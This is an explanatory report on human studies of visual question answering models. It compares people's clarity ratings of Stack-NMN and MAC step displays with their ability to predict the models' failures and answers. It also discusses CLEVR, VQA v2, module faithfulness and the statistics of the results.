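# Do People Understand a Visual Reasoning Model, or Only Feel That They Do? Human Studies of Rating and Prediction

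## The two questions put to people, and the models they were asked about

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Some VQA models also show people intermediate outputs, which the model produces on the way to its answer, such as a heatmap over the image, the name of a reasoning step, or a sentence of justification. Developers often present these as explanations of how the model works. Researchers have tested that claim on people, mostly between 2018 and 2024, using models that newer systems have since replaced.

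*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) introduces a model that works in visible steps. The paper's introductory example asks whether any spheres lie to the left of the small grey block in a computer-drawn scene of cubes, cylinders and spheres. The model's display would run roughly as follows. It first shows the label "Find", highlights the words "small gray block" and puts a bright patch over that block in the image. It then shows "Transform" and highlights "left", and the patch moves to the spheres on that side. At "Answer", the model turns the final patch into a yes or a no.

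Hu and colleagues asked people viewing a model's step-by-step display whether it was clear what the model was doing at each step. They also hid the final answer and asked people to predict whether the model would get it right. They knew of no earlier human test of such displays in VQA. People can't be wrong about whether a display feels clear to them, but researchers can check their predictions against what the model did. A person may therefore call every step clear and still predict no better than chance.

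### Blocks and photographs

The blocks come from CLEVR, a synthetic dataset that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built to find out what VQA models could and could not do. It contains 100,000 rendered images and about a million questions, which a program generated from templates. Each image shows three to ten objects, each of which is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. The dataset is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues worried that VQA models were getting right answers in a similar way.

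Every CLEVR question comes with a functional program, a list of simple operations that yields the answer when a computer runs it on the true description of the scene. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Longer questions chain more operations together, such as finding an object, moving to whatever stands behind it and reading off its colour. This makes CLEVR convenient for studying explanations, because each question has a correct procedure that anyone can compare with the steps a model displays. But CLEVR's scenes are simple, and Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system might do well on them and fail in real settings. Similarly, people who can follow a model's display for six plain objects on a grey floor may not be able to follow it for a real scene.

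Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, built the original VQA dataset from messier images, 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. Online workers wrote three questions about each photograph, 614,163 in all. They were told to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human could answer by looking. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer scores 1 if at least three of the ten gave the same answer, 2/3 if two did, 1/3 if one did and 0 if none did. Because the score is graded, researchers who ask people to predict whether a model will be "right" or "wrong" on this dataset have to choose a cutoff score.

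The photographs also created a problem that matters a good deal for prediction. Workers wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they seldom asked about things that were not there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the picture, scores 87%. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". To counter this, they built VQA v2, a second version of the dataset with about 1.1 million image-question pairs. For each old question, workers looked through 24 similar photographs and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. The model that had won the 2016 VQA challenge, when trained only on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old data and 54.2% on the new pairs.

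A model with habits like these can be quite easy to predict. Someone who has noticed that it nearly always answers "yes" to a certain kind of question can predict its answer without looking at an explanation or even the picture. So good prediction on photographs doesn't by itself mean that anyone followed the model's reasoning.

### What the models display

**Attention maps** are the oldest type of display in these studies. A typical VQA model of the period divides the image into a grid of, for example, 14 by 14 cells and represents each cell as a list of numbers. An attention step gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the weighted average of the cells to the rest of the network. The attention map overlays these weights on the image. Word attention weights the words in the question in the same way, so "left" may be highlighted more strongly than "there".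 Models that reason in several steps produce a new pair of maps at each step. The model does use these weights in its computation, but they only show how much each cell contributed to the average, not what the later layers did with it.

Gradient heatmaps look much the same to a viewer, and come from a calculation that researchers run after the model has answered. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on the last layers of the image network, where the picture has become a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $y$ for the model's score for one particular answer. Grad-CAM first computes how much $y$ would rise for a small increase in each cell of $A^k$, and averages this over the $Z$ cells of the map:

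$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its $\alpha_k$, adds up the results, and sets negative values to zero. This gives a rough heatmap of the regions that raised the score for that answer. Choosing another answer gives another heatmap. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only gradients, so it also works on VQA models that have no attention step.

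A modular network adds labels to the heatmaps. Its designers define a small set of modules in advance, such as Find, Transform and Answer, each a small neural network with its own job. A controller uses the question to select which module to apply at each step. For "how many objects are right of the blue object?" a sensible order would be Find with "blue", Transform with "right", then Answer with "how many". The labels make the display far easier to read, but people chose them before training began, so a module called Find may not have learned to find things.

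Written reasons are the most familiar display today. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, distinguish a chain of thought, the steps a language model writes out as it works towards an answer, from a post-hoc explanation, which the model gives to justify an answer it has already given.

### What researchers ask of the viewer

Subjective understanding is a person's rating of how clear they find a model's reasoning or explanation. The other questions in this literature are kinds of forward prediction, in which a person predicts what the model will do on an input before seeing its output.

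The most common kind of prediction is failure prediction, where the person says whether the model will be right or wrong. Some papers call it failure detection or correctness prediction. A harder kind is answer prediction, where the person must name the model's exact output, mistakes included. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, used both and called answer prediction "knowledge prediction". The model in their study had 1,000 possible answers. To predict that it will call a green umbrella "white", a person needs some idea of how it goes wrong. Psychologists call a person's working idea of how a system behaves a mental model.

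In counterfactual prediction, people say what the model would do if the input changed. Papers use "counterfactual" for two different tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described a task in which people say what would have to change in the input to get a particular output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because predictions are easier to collect at scale than inventive edits. Later work, including that of Hong and Roth, has mostly followed the second design, and "counterfactual prediction" here means that one.

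All of these tasks bear on simulatability, the degree to which a person, or a program standing in for one, can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. The idea owes much to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who complained that the field was judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three classes:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher measures whether the diagnoses improve. This is the most convincing evidence and the most expensive.
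- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that researchers can recruit members of the public in larger numbers and for less money.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people at all. A formal property stands in for quality, for instance how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this best suited to types of model that human studies had already shown to be interpretable.

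Doshi-Velez and Kim give forward simulation as an example of a human-grounded task. A person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Hu and colleagues also classify both of their questions, the clarity rating and the failure prediction, as human-grounded. It is unclear whether success on a simplified task carries over to real work, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this among the field's unsolved problems.

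Forward simulation also has a practical flaw. Hase and Bansal pointed out that many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single input, shows the predicted probability, so a person can read off the answer without simulating the model. A fair test has to use explanations that leave out the answer, or give people explanations for some examples and then test them on others.

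### A convincing explanation that is not the model's own

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator added to a model and trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns to sound like a person explaining, but nothing in that training ties its sentences to what the model did.

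For example, a CLEVR scene from Johnson and colleagues contains a grey cylinder and two brown cubes, one of them behind the cylinder, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The full program finds the cylinder, selects whatever is behind it, keeps the cube and reports its colour, brown. But because both cubes are brown, a model can ignore the cylinder, report the colour of either cube and still answer correctly. Suppose an attached generator explains that model's answer by writing, "The large cube stands behind the cylinder, and it is brown." This is true of the picture, and most people would call the explanation clear, but it is false as an account of how the model answered, because the model never located the cylinder.

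If the front cube is repainted red, someone who believed the explanation will expect the model to output "brown" again, but a model that gives the color of any cube may well output "red". An unfaithful explanation can therefore raise a clarity rating while making a prediction less accurate.

### Reading the scores

Clarity ratings usually come on a Likert scale, a short list of ordered options, each with a number. Hu and colleagues offered "clear", "mostly clear", "somewhat unclear" and "unclear", worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and averaged the points. An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose "mostly clear", or that half chose "clear" and half "somewhat unclear", so the share of each option is worth checking where a paper gives it.

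Prediction scores are percentages correct, and they mean little without a baseline. One baseline is the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing (50% for a yes-or-no question, 25% for a choice among four). Another is the base rate, the share of test items on which the model is right, which is also the score of a person who answers "correct" every time. In the failure-prediction test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the base rate was 58.29%, so a participant who scored 60% was less than two points above it. Hu and colleagues chose their items so that the model was right on half of them, which makes the base rate 50%, the same as the chance level. A score of 60% in their study would be ten points above the base rate.

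Scores also wobble with the luck of who took part and which items came up. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured score, built by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent judgements it is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose people are right 58% of the time on a test where chance is 50%. With 100 judgements, the interval runs from about 48% to 68%, so they could still be guessing. With 400, it runs from about 53% to 63%, and guessing looks unlikely. The formula makes the interval too narrow when each person makes many judgements. One person's judgements tend to be similar, so $n$ of them carry less information than judgements from $n$ separate people. If two groups' intervals overlap, the groups may not differ, but the overlap isn't conclusive.

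The studies also differ in design. In a between-subjects study, each person sees only one condition, for example heatmaps or no heatmaps, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects study, each person goes through both. This removes the differences between individuals, so the study needs fewer participants, but people carry what they learn in the first condition into the second. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave each worker a single task because anyone already familiar with the model would have had an advantage. Hase and Bansal combined the two designs. They randomly assigned participants to one explanation method, then had them predict the model's output on the same items before and after seeing the explanations. They credit any gain to the explanations alone, although in one of their tests participants also saw the training examples again, which could have helped a little.

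## Stack-NMN and MAC: clear steps and failure prediction

Hu and colleagues compared two models that answer questions in steps. Their own model, Stack-NMN (Stack Neural Module Network), names each step. The other, MAC, was more accurate but shows attention maps without names. People rated Stack-NMN much clearer, but they weren't reliably better at predicting its failures than MAC's. The version of Stack-NMN they rated clearest had the lowest prediction score in the study.

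### How Stack-NMN answers a question

*Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, traces neural module networks back to Andreas and colleagues in 2016. Their system used a language parser to split a question into sub-tasks, then connected one module for each. Later systems trained a component to choose the modules. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works by making small adjustments, but choosing a module is all or nothing. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, where the system tries out choices and gets a reward for good ones. They also had to show it the right sequence of modules for many training questions. Hu and colleagues report that without these sequences, their own previous model's accuracy on CLEVR fell from 83.7% to 69.0%, and a competing model failed to train.

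Stack-NMN gets around the problem by running all of its modules at every step and blending the results. It has nine:

- Find compares the image with the current question words and produces an attention map, such as a bright patch over the grey block.
- Transform takes an existing map and moves it according to the words, for example from the block to whatever is on its left.
- And and Or merge two maps by keeping the smaller or the larger value in each cell. Filter runs Find and merges the result with an earlier map using And.
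- Scene makes a map from the image alone, ignoring the words.
- Answer turns one map into a score for every possible answer, and Compare does the same with two maps.
- NoOp does nothing. It pads out short sequences to a fixed length.

The controller sets the weights for the blend. A network first reads the question in both directions and turns each word into a list of numbers, $h_s$. At each step $t$, the controller combines a summary of the whole question with the words it used at the previous step, giving a new list $u$. From $u$ it computes

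$$w^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(u)), \qquad c_t = \sum_{s} a_{t,s}\, h_s$$

Here MLP is a small neural network, and softmax converts its output into $w^{(t)}$, which holds one positive weight for each of the nine modules. The weights add up to one. $a_{t,s}$ is the attention on word $s$, so $c_t$ is a blend of the question's words. This blend specifies what the modules look for, such as "small gray block".

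The stack lets the model keep one map while it works on another, which some questions require. One such question is "Is the red cube the same size as the thing left of the blue ball?" Find puts a map of the red cube on the stack, and a second Find puts a map of the blue ball on top of it. Transform takes off the top map, moves it left and puts the result back. Compare then takes off both maps and produces an answer. Because modules can only reach the top of the stack, they have to behave rather like functions in a computer program, which take inputs and return a result.

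If $A^{(t)}_m$ is the stack as module $m$ would leave it, the stack for the next step is

$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_m w^{(t)}_m A^{(t)}_m$$

The model adds up the scores from Answer and Compare over all steps, using the same weights, to get the final answer. Every part of this is smooth, so gradient descent can train the whole model from questions and answers alone.

The display shows only the module with the largest weight at each step. This leaves out little, because after training a single module typically received over 98% of the weight. When Hu and colleagues replaced the weighted blend of modules with a hard choice of the top one, accuracy fell by less than four points.

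### What an expert layout adds

An expert layout is the correct sequence of modules for a training question, supplied from outside. Stack-NMN can train without one. When it does use one, training adds a penalty whenever the module weights differ from the expert's choice. The penalty raised accuracy on CLEVR from 93.0% to 96.5% and pushed the weight on the top module above 99.99%.

The penalty applies only to the choice of module, not to the module's output. If the expert layout calls for Find with "blue ball", the model is penalized for choosing Transform, but it is not directly penalized for a Find that highlights the red cube. Only the final answer constrains the map, and a later module may be able to compensate for a bad one. A model can therefore learn to display the expert layout's steps in the right order without carrying them out as intended.

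### MAC: twelve steps of the same kind

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, disliked the rigid structure of module networks and their need for outside programs. Their MAC network has no library of modules. It chains together copies of one general-purpose cell, 12 of them by default, and each cell has three parts:

- The control unit spreads attention over the question words, which fixes what this step is about.
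- The read unit compares each image cell with the control unit's output and with the result so far, and uses the resulting attention map to average the cells.
- The write unit merges that average into a running memory, which goes on to the next step.

After the last step, a small network combines the memory with the question and picks one of 28 answers.

Hudson and Manning illustrate this with a question that describes a purple cylinder only through its neighbours. A three-step MAC attends first to a tiny blue block, then to the sphere in front of it, and finally to the cylinder. The full model scored 98.9% on CLEVR, compared with 92.6% for people in an earlier study.

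They also argued that MAC was transparent, because the question can influence what the model takes from the image only through attention weights and similar gates. As evidence, they presented example attention maps with their own interpretations. In one, the model appears to count two groups of objects and add up the totals. Researchers can nearly always find a few maps that seem to make sense, so these examples don't show how an outsider would interpret a typical one.

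### The two tasks on Mechanical Turk

Hu and colleagues recruited outsiders on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.50 per example. They tested three models: Stack-NMN with expert layouts, Stack-NMN without them, and MAC.

Workers rated how clear the steps were in 200 examples from each model, using the four-point scale, where 4 means "clear". Each display showed the image attention and the most attended words at every step, plus the model's final answer. For Stack-NMN, it also showed the name of the selected module.

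For failure prediction, the researchers collected 100 successes and 100 failures from each model and hid the final answer.

| Model | Mean clarity (1–4) | Failures predicted correctly | 95% interval | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layout | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layout | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

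Hu and colleagues conclude that Stack-NMN is more interpretable than MAC on both the subjective and the objective measure. They say this fits a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since MAC was the most accurate model and the least clear. But there was no such trade-off in the ratings within Stack-NMN, where the version with expert layouts was more accurate and was also rated clearer.

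The human study used only CLEVR, whose images show coloured blocks, although Stack-NMN can also answer questions about photographs, with about 64% accuracy on VQA v2.

### How much the numbers can bear

The paper gives no margins of error for the clarity ratings and doesn't test whether the prediction scores differ from one another. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this report's own. They use only the paper's published figures and treat the 200 judgements per model as independent.

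The clarity gap between Stack-NMN and MAC is very unlikely to be due to chance. MAC and the version of Stack-NMN without expert layouts differ by 0.87 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Even if every rating had been a 1 or a 4, which gives the widest possible spread, that gap would be about six times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about two standard errors. With the widest spread, the gap of 0.14 between the two versions of Stack-NMN would be only 1.2 standard errors. It could reach the threshold if the ratings varied little, but the averages alone don't show whether they did.

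The prediction scores are much weaker evidence. They correspond to 109 correct judgements out of 200 for Stack-NMN with expert layouts, 125 for Stack-NMN without them, and 113 for MAC. Guessing would give about 100, and only the 125 has an interval that excludes chance. If workers knew the correct judgement for some examples and flipped a coin on the rest, they would need to know it for 25% of the examples to match the score for Stack-NMN without expert layouts. The share would be 13% for MAC and 9% for Stack-NMN with expert layouts.

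It's tempting to say that people could predict Stack-NMN's failures but not MAC's, since one interval excludes chance and the other doesn't. But MAC missed by a hair. One more correct judgement, 114 instead of 113, would have lifted the bottom of its interval above 50%. To compare two models, one has to test the difference between them directly:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{200} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{200}}}$$

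Stack-NMN without expert layouts differs from MAC by 6 points ($z$ is about 1.2) and from the expert-layout version by 8 points ($z$ is about 1.6). Neither difference is significant at the 5% level, which requires $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The study was too small to show whether the models are equally predictable. With 200 judgements per model, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 14 points. The same chance of detecting a gap of 8 points would have required about 590 judgements per model, and a gap of 6 points roughly 1,050.

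Assuming independence also makes the results look more precise than they are. The paper doesn't say how many workers took part or how many examples each one judged. Suppose ten workers judged 20 examples each, and judgements by the same worker had a modest correlation of 0.1. The margin of error on the 62.5% would grow from 6.7 points to about 11.4, and the interval would start at 51%. With fewer workers, the interval could easily include chance.

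Hu and colleagues set out to test whether modular structure itself makes a model more interpretable. Both versions of Stack-NMN are modular, so it seems fair to count both. Participants' judgements were correct in 234 of 400 cases (58.5%) for the two versions combined and in 56.5% of cases for MAC, a two-point difference that is well within the noise.

The paper gives good evidence that people find Stack-NMN's steps clearer than MAC's. Its evidence that they can also predict Stack-NMN's successes and failures better is weaker, because the difference could easily be due to chance and appears for only one of the two versions.

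Later accounts still repeat the claim without this qualification. Hu and colleagues republished the work in a journal in 2021, and the abstract again described Stack-NMN as "more interpretable to human evaluators". XAITK's *Multi-step salience with neural modular networks*, an entry in an online toolkit for explainable AI, describes MAC, the more accurate non-modular model, as "not explainable". Yet people predicted MAC's failures slightly better than they predicted those of the Stack-NMN version rated clearest.

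### Differences between the displays

The clarity gap is a solid result, but it has more than one possible cause. The most obvious is the module names. Workers who saw "Find" beside a bright patch knew what was supposed to be happening, while workers who saw MAC had to guess from the maps and the highlighted words. Workers can see a module's name but not whether the module does what its name says. So although the names are arguably the whole point of a modular network, a simple check would be to show Stack-NMN's maps without them, and again with the names shuffled. If the maps still received high ratings with shuffled names, the ratings would have little to do with how the model works.

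MAC's displays were also longer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they used MAC's default of 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN needed on average. Someone following 12 pairs of maps for a three-part question will probably find some of them puzzling. The displays could have been shorter, because Hudson and Manning also trained versions of MAC with fewer steps, including the three-step one in their example.

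Comparing ratings with predictions has its own problem, because workers saw the model's final answer when rating but not when predicting. Someone who knows that the model answered "yes" can read the steps backwards and see how they lead to a yes, but without the answer they have to work forwards. So when the same model gets a high clarity rating and a poor prediction score, part of the gap may come from the missing answer rather than an illusion of understanding.

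The rating and prediction tasks may also have used different mixes of successes and failures. Half of the prediction examples were failures. If the researchers drew the rating examples at random, nearly all of them would have been successes, since even the least accurate model was right 93% of the time.

The prediction scores also depend on which failures the workers saw. Each model contributed 100 of its own, and the three models don't fail equally often or, presumably, on the same questions. Stack-NMN gets about one question in 14 wrong without expert layouts and about one in 29 with them, while MAC gets about one in 90 wrong. A very accurate model's failures are likely to be subtle. Hudson and Manning found that most of MAC's errors on CLEVR were counts that were off by one, or cases where one object mostly hid another. The attention map for a count of five may look sensible when the right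 number is six, so a worker could understand MAC as well as anyone can and still miss the error. This may help explain why people spotted failures most often for Stack-NMN without expert layouts, the model that fails most.

One fix would be to use the same questions for every model, chosen so that each model answers half of them correctly. Workers might still detect errors by solving the question themselves and noticing that the maps highlight the wrong object. This objection applies to failure prediction in general.

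### The expert-layout conjecture

Hu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on expert layouts may learn to imitate them, which would explain the awkward result for those layouts. The model would then display intuitive steps that may not be how it solves the problem. The unsupervised model has no layouts to imitate, so it learns steps because they help it get the answer. Those steps might look a little stranger but reveal more about how the model solves the problem.

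This appealing idea would explain how a display can become clearer and less informative at the same time, but the 8-point difference, with a $z$ of 1.6, may be due to chance. The supervised version also makes half as many mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see.

In one sense, the layout is how the supervised model solves the problem, because more than 99.99% of the weight goes to the module on display. The steps can mislead viewers only if the modules don't do what their names suggest, for example if Find doesn't reliably find things or Transform doesn't reliably move the map. So the conjecture amounts to the claim that layout supervision makes the modules' behavior match their names less closely, or at least makes people trust the names more than they should.

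CLEVR is a good dataset for testing this conjecture because a researcher could compute from the scene description which objects each Find step should highlight, then compare them with the map. If the conjecture is right, the supervised model should choose the expected modules more often but produce worse maps. A second test would move the highlight to a different block after Find has highlighted the grey one, then let the remaining steps run. If each step does what its name describes, the answer should now be correct for the other block. A third test would hide the module names from people before they make predictions. If the names mislead viewers of the supervised model, hiding them should improve those viewers' predictions.

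Hu's doctoral thesis, *Structured Models for Vision-and-Language Reasoning* (2020), devotes a chapter to Stack-NMN. It presents the same human study and conjecture without adding a test.

### Do the modules do what their names say?

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, ran a test close to the first of these, but on other models and data. They complained that earlier work had judged module outputs mostly by looking at a few examples. They mentioned the human study of Stack-NMN as a different approach and proposed checking the outputs directly.

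For images, they used NLVR2, a dataset where a model sees two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true. For the sentence "All the dogs are black," the program finds and counts the dogs, then filters for the black ones, counts those, and checks whether the two counts are equal. In one example, a basic module network correctly answers "False", but its find module misses a dog because finding and filtering have merged into a single operation. Someone reading the program would expect find to pick out every dog, and would be wrong about what the model did even though its answer was right.

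To measure how common this is, they had experts draw the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples. They then scored each module's output with F1, which combines the share of the module's chosen boxes that were right and the share of the right boxes that it chose. A perfect score is 1, but their models could reach at most 0.89, because an object detector proposes the boxes beforehand and doesn't always propose the right ones.

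They also gave the models the correct program for every sentence, in both training and testing. This is stronger help than Stack-NMN's expert layouts, since the model can't choose a wrong module.

| Visual model | Accuracy | Faithfulness of module outputs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
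| The same, with each module seeing only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate of these module networks was by far the least faithful. Its counting module had access to visual features as well as the probabilities from the previous step, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the find module gives meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but the network still gives the correct count of three. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the visual features so that the counting module could only add up the probabilities, the earlier modules had to do more of the finding and filtering, and faithfulness rose to 0.28.

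The counting module in the Hu group's previous system inspired the flexible counting module, and Stack-NMN's modules also largely follow that system. Stack-NMN's Answer module also receives visual features, averaged using the attention map, so it has some of the same freedom to compensate for a poor map. None of these papers measured whether it does.

Information can also leak through the words, because modern language networks represent each word in a way that depends on its neighbours. In the phrase "red car", the representation of "car" may already include the fact that the car is red, in which case the find module can pick out red cars and leave nothing for filter to remove. In another of their examples, find failed to select any llamas, probably because the sentence was about llamas eating and the ones in the picture weren't. Blanking out the other words fixed it. Stack-NMN reads its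 question with a network that also mixes information between words, so the representation behind a highlighted "block" on the display may include information from other words.

The most effective remedy was to supervise the modules' outputs as well as the choice of modules. Subramanian and colleagues first trained find and filter on a separate dataset that records where the objects are. Combined with blanking words, this greatly improved the score, to 0.47, about half the maximum, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the flexible model. The results also varied by object. The average for find was 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 on safety pins, so a viewer who learns to trust the display on dogs will be badly misled on safety pins.

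This shows that the mechanism behind the conjecture about expert layouts is possible, since a model can follow the correct program exactly while its modules do something else. But the conjecture also requires that supervised layouts make things worse than free ones, and the image experiments can't show that because every model in them had the correct programs.

The paper's experiments on text come a little closer. They used DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, and scored how faithful the modules were, with lower scores meaning more faithful. A model with programs for some of its training questions, but no supervision of module outputs, scored 11.2. Two models without any programs scored 9.5 and 6.9, which is the direction the conjecture predicts. However, Subramanian and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and the models may have differed in other ways, so it's a hint at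 best. Adding supervision of module outputs to the model with programs improved its score to 6.5.

None of this involved asking people to predict anything. A separate experiment is needed to test the natural expectation that more faithful modules make failures easier to predict.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes work by Liu and colleagues on a module network that marks out objects in an image. They applied the network's last module, which draws the final outline, to the intermediate steps to see what each had selected. Most modules did what their names describe, but one had become a preparatory step for the others. The review also notes that the known remedies have drawbacks, since restricting a module leaves it less capacity to learn and supervising it requires extra annotations.

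Later systems try to avoid the problem by not training the modules together. In *ViperGPT* (2023), a language model writes a short Python program for each question, and the program calls existing vision models trained for specific jobs. The paper claims that this guarantees faithfulness "by construction". The claim is reasonable, within limits, because the computer runs the program exactly as written, and an object detector that was trained separately could not have learned to adapt its outputs to the counting step.

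Such programs can still be wrong. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) found that ViperGPT's accuracy depends heavily on which language model writes the code. GPT-4o produced correct programs, while another set of programs contained logical errors on two of the tasks. Failures from such errors are much easier to predict than failures from an unfaithful module, because anyone who can read code can see the mistake.

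The vision models can be wrong too, and in a similar system called VisProg they were the main source of error. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 random examples from each of three datasets, which found very few faulty programs. One question was whether there was a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program was reasonable. It located both objects and used a vision model to check each one. The vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop, which was in fact plastic, and the final answer was a wrong "no". Because the intermediate output is a plain statement about a visible object, a person who looks at the laptop has a decent chance of predicting the failure.

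## Predicting the answers and failures of a VQA model

Hu and colleagues compared three models, so they couldn't rule out that one model's failures were easier to spot than another's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one model and varied what people saw. People became much better at predicting the model after practising on 50 examples with feedback, but attention maps and other explanations brought no measurable further gain. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the study, along with tests of people who had no practice.

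### A model with strong habits

The researchers nicknamed their model Vicki. Its design comes from *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, in which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016) argued that a VQA model should attend to the words of the question as well as to regions of the image. The network condenses the question into a summary, uses the summary to weight the image regions, and then uses the weighted image to weight the words. It does this at the level of single words, phrases of up to three words, and the whole question.

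Write $\hat q$ and $\hat v$ for the weighted averages of the question and the image, with $w$, $p$ and $s$ marking the word, phrase and whole-question levels. The network combines them in order:

$$h^w = \tanh\big(W_w(\hat q^w + \hat v^w)\big)$$
$$h^p = \tanh\big(W_p[\hat q^p + \hat v^p,\; h^w]\big)$$
$$h^s = \tanh\big(W_s[\hat q^s + \hat v^s,\; h^p]\big)$$

The $W$s are learned matrices, tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and the square brackets join two lists end to end. A final softmax turns $h^s$ into a probability for each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. According to Lu and colleagues, these cover about 87% of the answers people gave. The model answered roughly 60% of the VQA test questions correctly, compared with about 83% for people.

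Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, had already tested this type of network by feeding it questions a few words at a time. In 49% of cases, it reached its final answer by the halfway point. For 42% of the questions that appeared with at least 25 different images, the network gave the same answer on at least half the images. The repeated answer was often correct. On questions where the network repeated an answer for just over half the images, its accuracy was 60%, slightly above its overall 57%. VQA v2 was meant to counter this bias in the data. For example, people asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow.

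Vicki's habits are easiest to see when the question doesn't fit the picture, because it can't reject the question and must still choose one of its 1,000 answers. When asked "What color is the grass?" about a picture with no grass, it gave a dominant colour of the scene, such as blue. When asked what people were doing in a picture without people, it named something people might do there. When asked what a sign said, it named the most prominent object, such as "banana".

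### What people expected before any practice

For the 2017 version, 88 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly on 1,000 image-question pairs. They knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted Vicki's answer as correct if it matched at least three of the ten human answers. The workers' predictions were right 59.88% of the time, slightly worse than the 61.52% they would have got by always predicting success.

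The workers were too optimistic, predicting success 75.46% of the time. When their accuracy is calculated separately for Vicki's successes and failures and then averaged, they score 54.24%, compared with 50% for always predicting success. These figures imply that they expected a correct answer on about 79% of the questions Vicki got right and about 70% of those it got wrong. So they had some sense of what was hard for it, but missed most of its failures. They often expected it to answer counting questions correctly, although VQA models of the time were bad at counting.

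Another 173 workers predicted Vicki's exact answer correctly 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes", Vicki's most common answer on those items, would have been correct 15.79% of the time.

### Fifty examples of one question

To test whether practice helps, the researchers picked seven questions that come up often in the VQA dataset and showed each with 100 images. Vicki had a favourite answer to each one:

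| Subject of the question | Vicki's most common answer |
|---|---|
| Type of animal | dog |
| Time of day | daytime |
| People's activity | standing |
| Whether it is raining | no |
| Type of room | kitchen |
| Number of people | 1 |
| Colour of the umbrella | black |

Each worker did one task on one question, with 50 images for training and 50 for testing. Repeating the question made trends easier to notice. Workers predicting failures didn't see Vicki's answer, and those predicting answers chose from a menu of all 1,000 answers.

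After each training guess, workers in the feedback condition learned whether Vicki had been right or, in answer prediction, what it had answered. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier images. They had none of this during the test. Workers without feedback went through the same 100 images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 280 workers for the final study, and recruitment was slow because nobody could take part twice.

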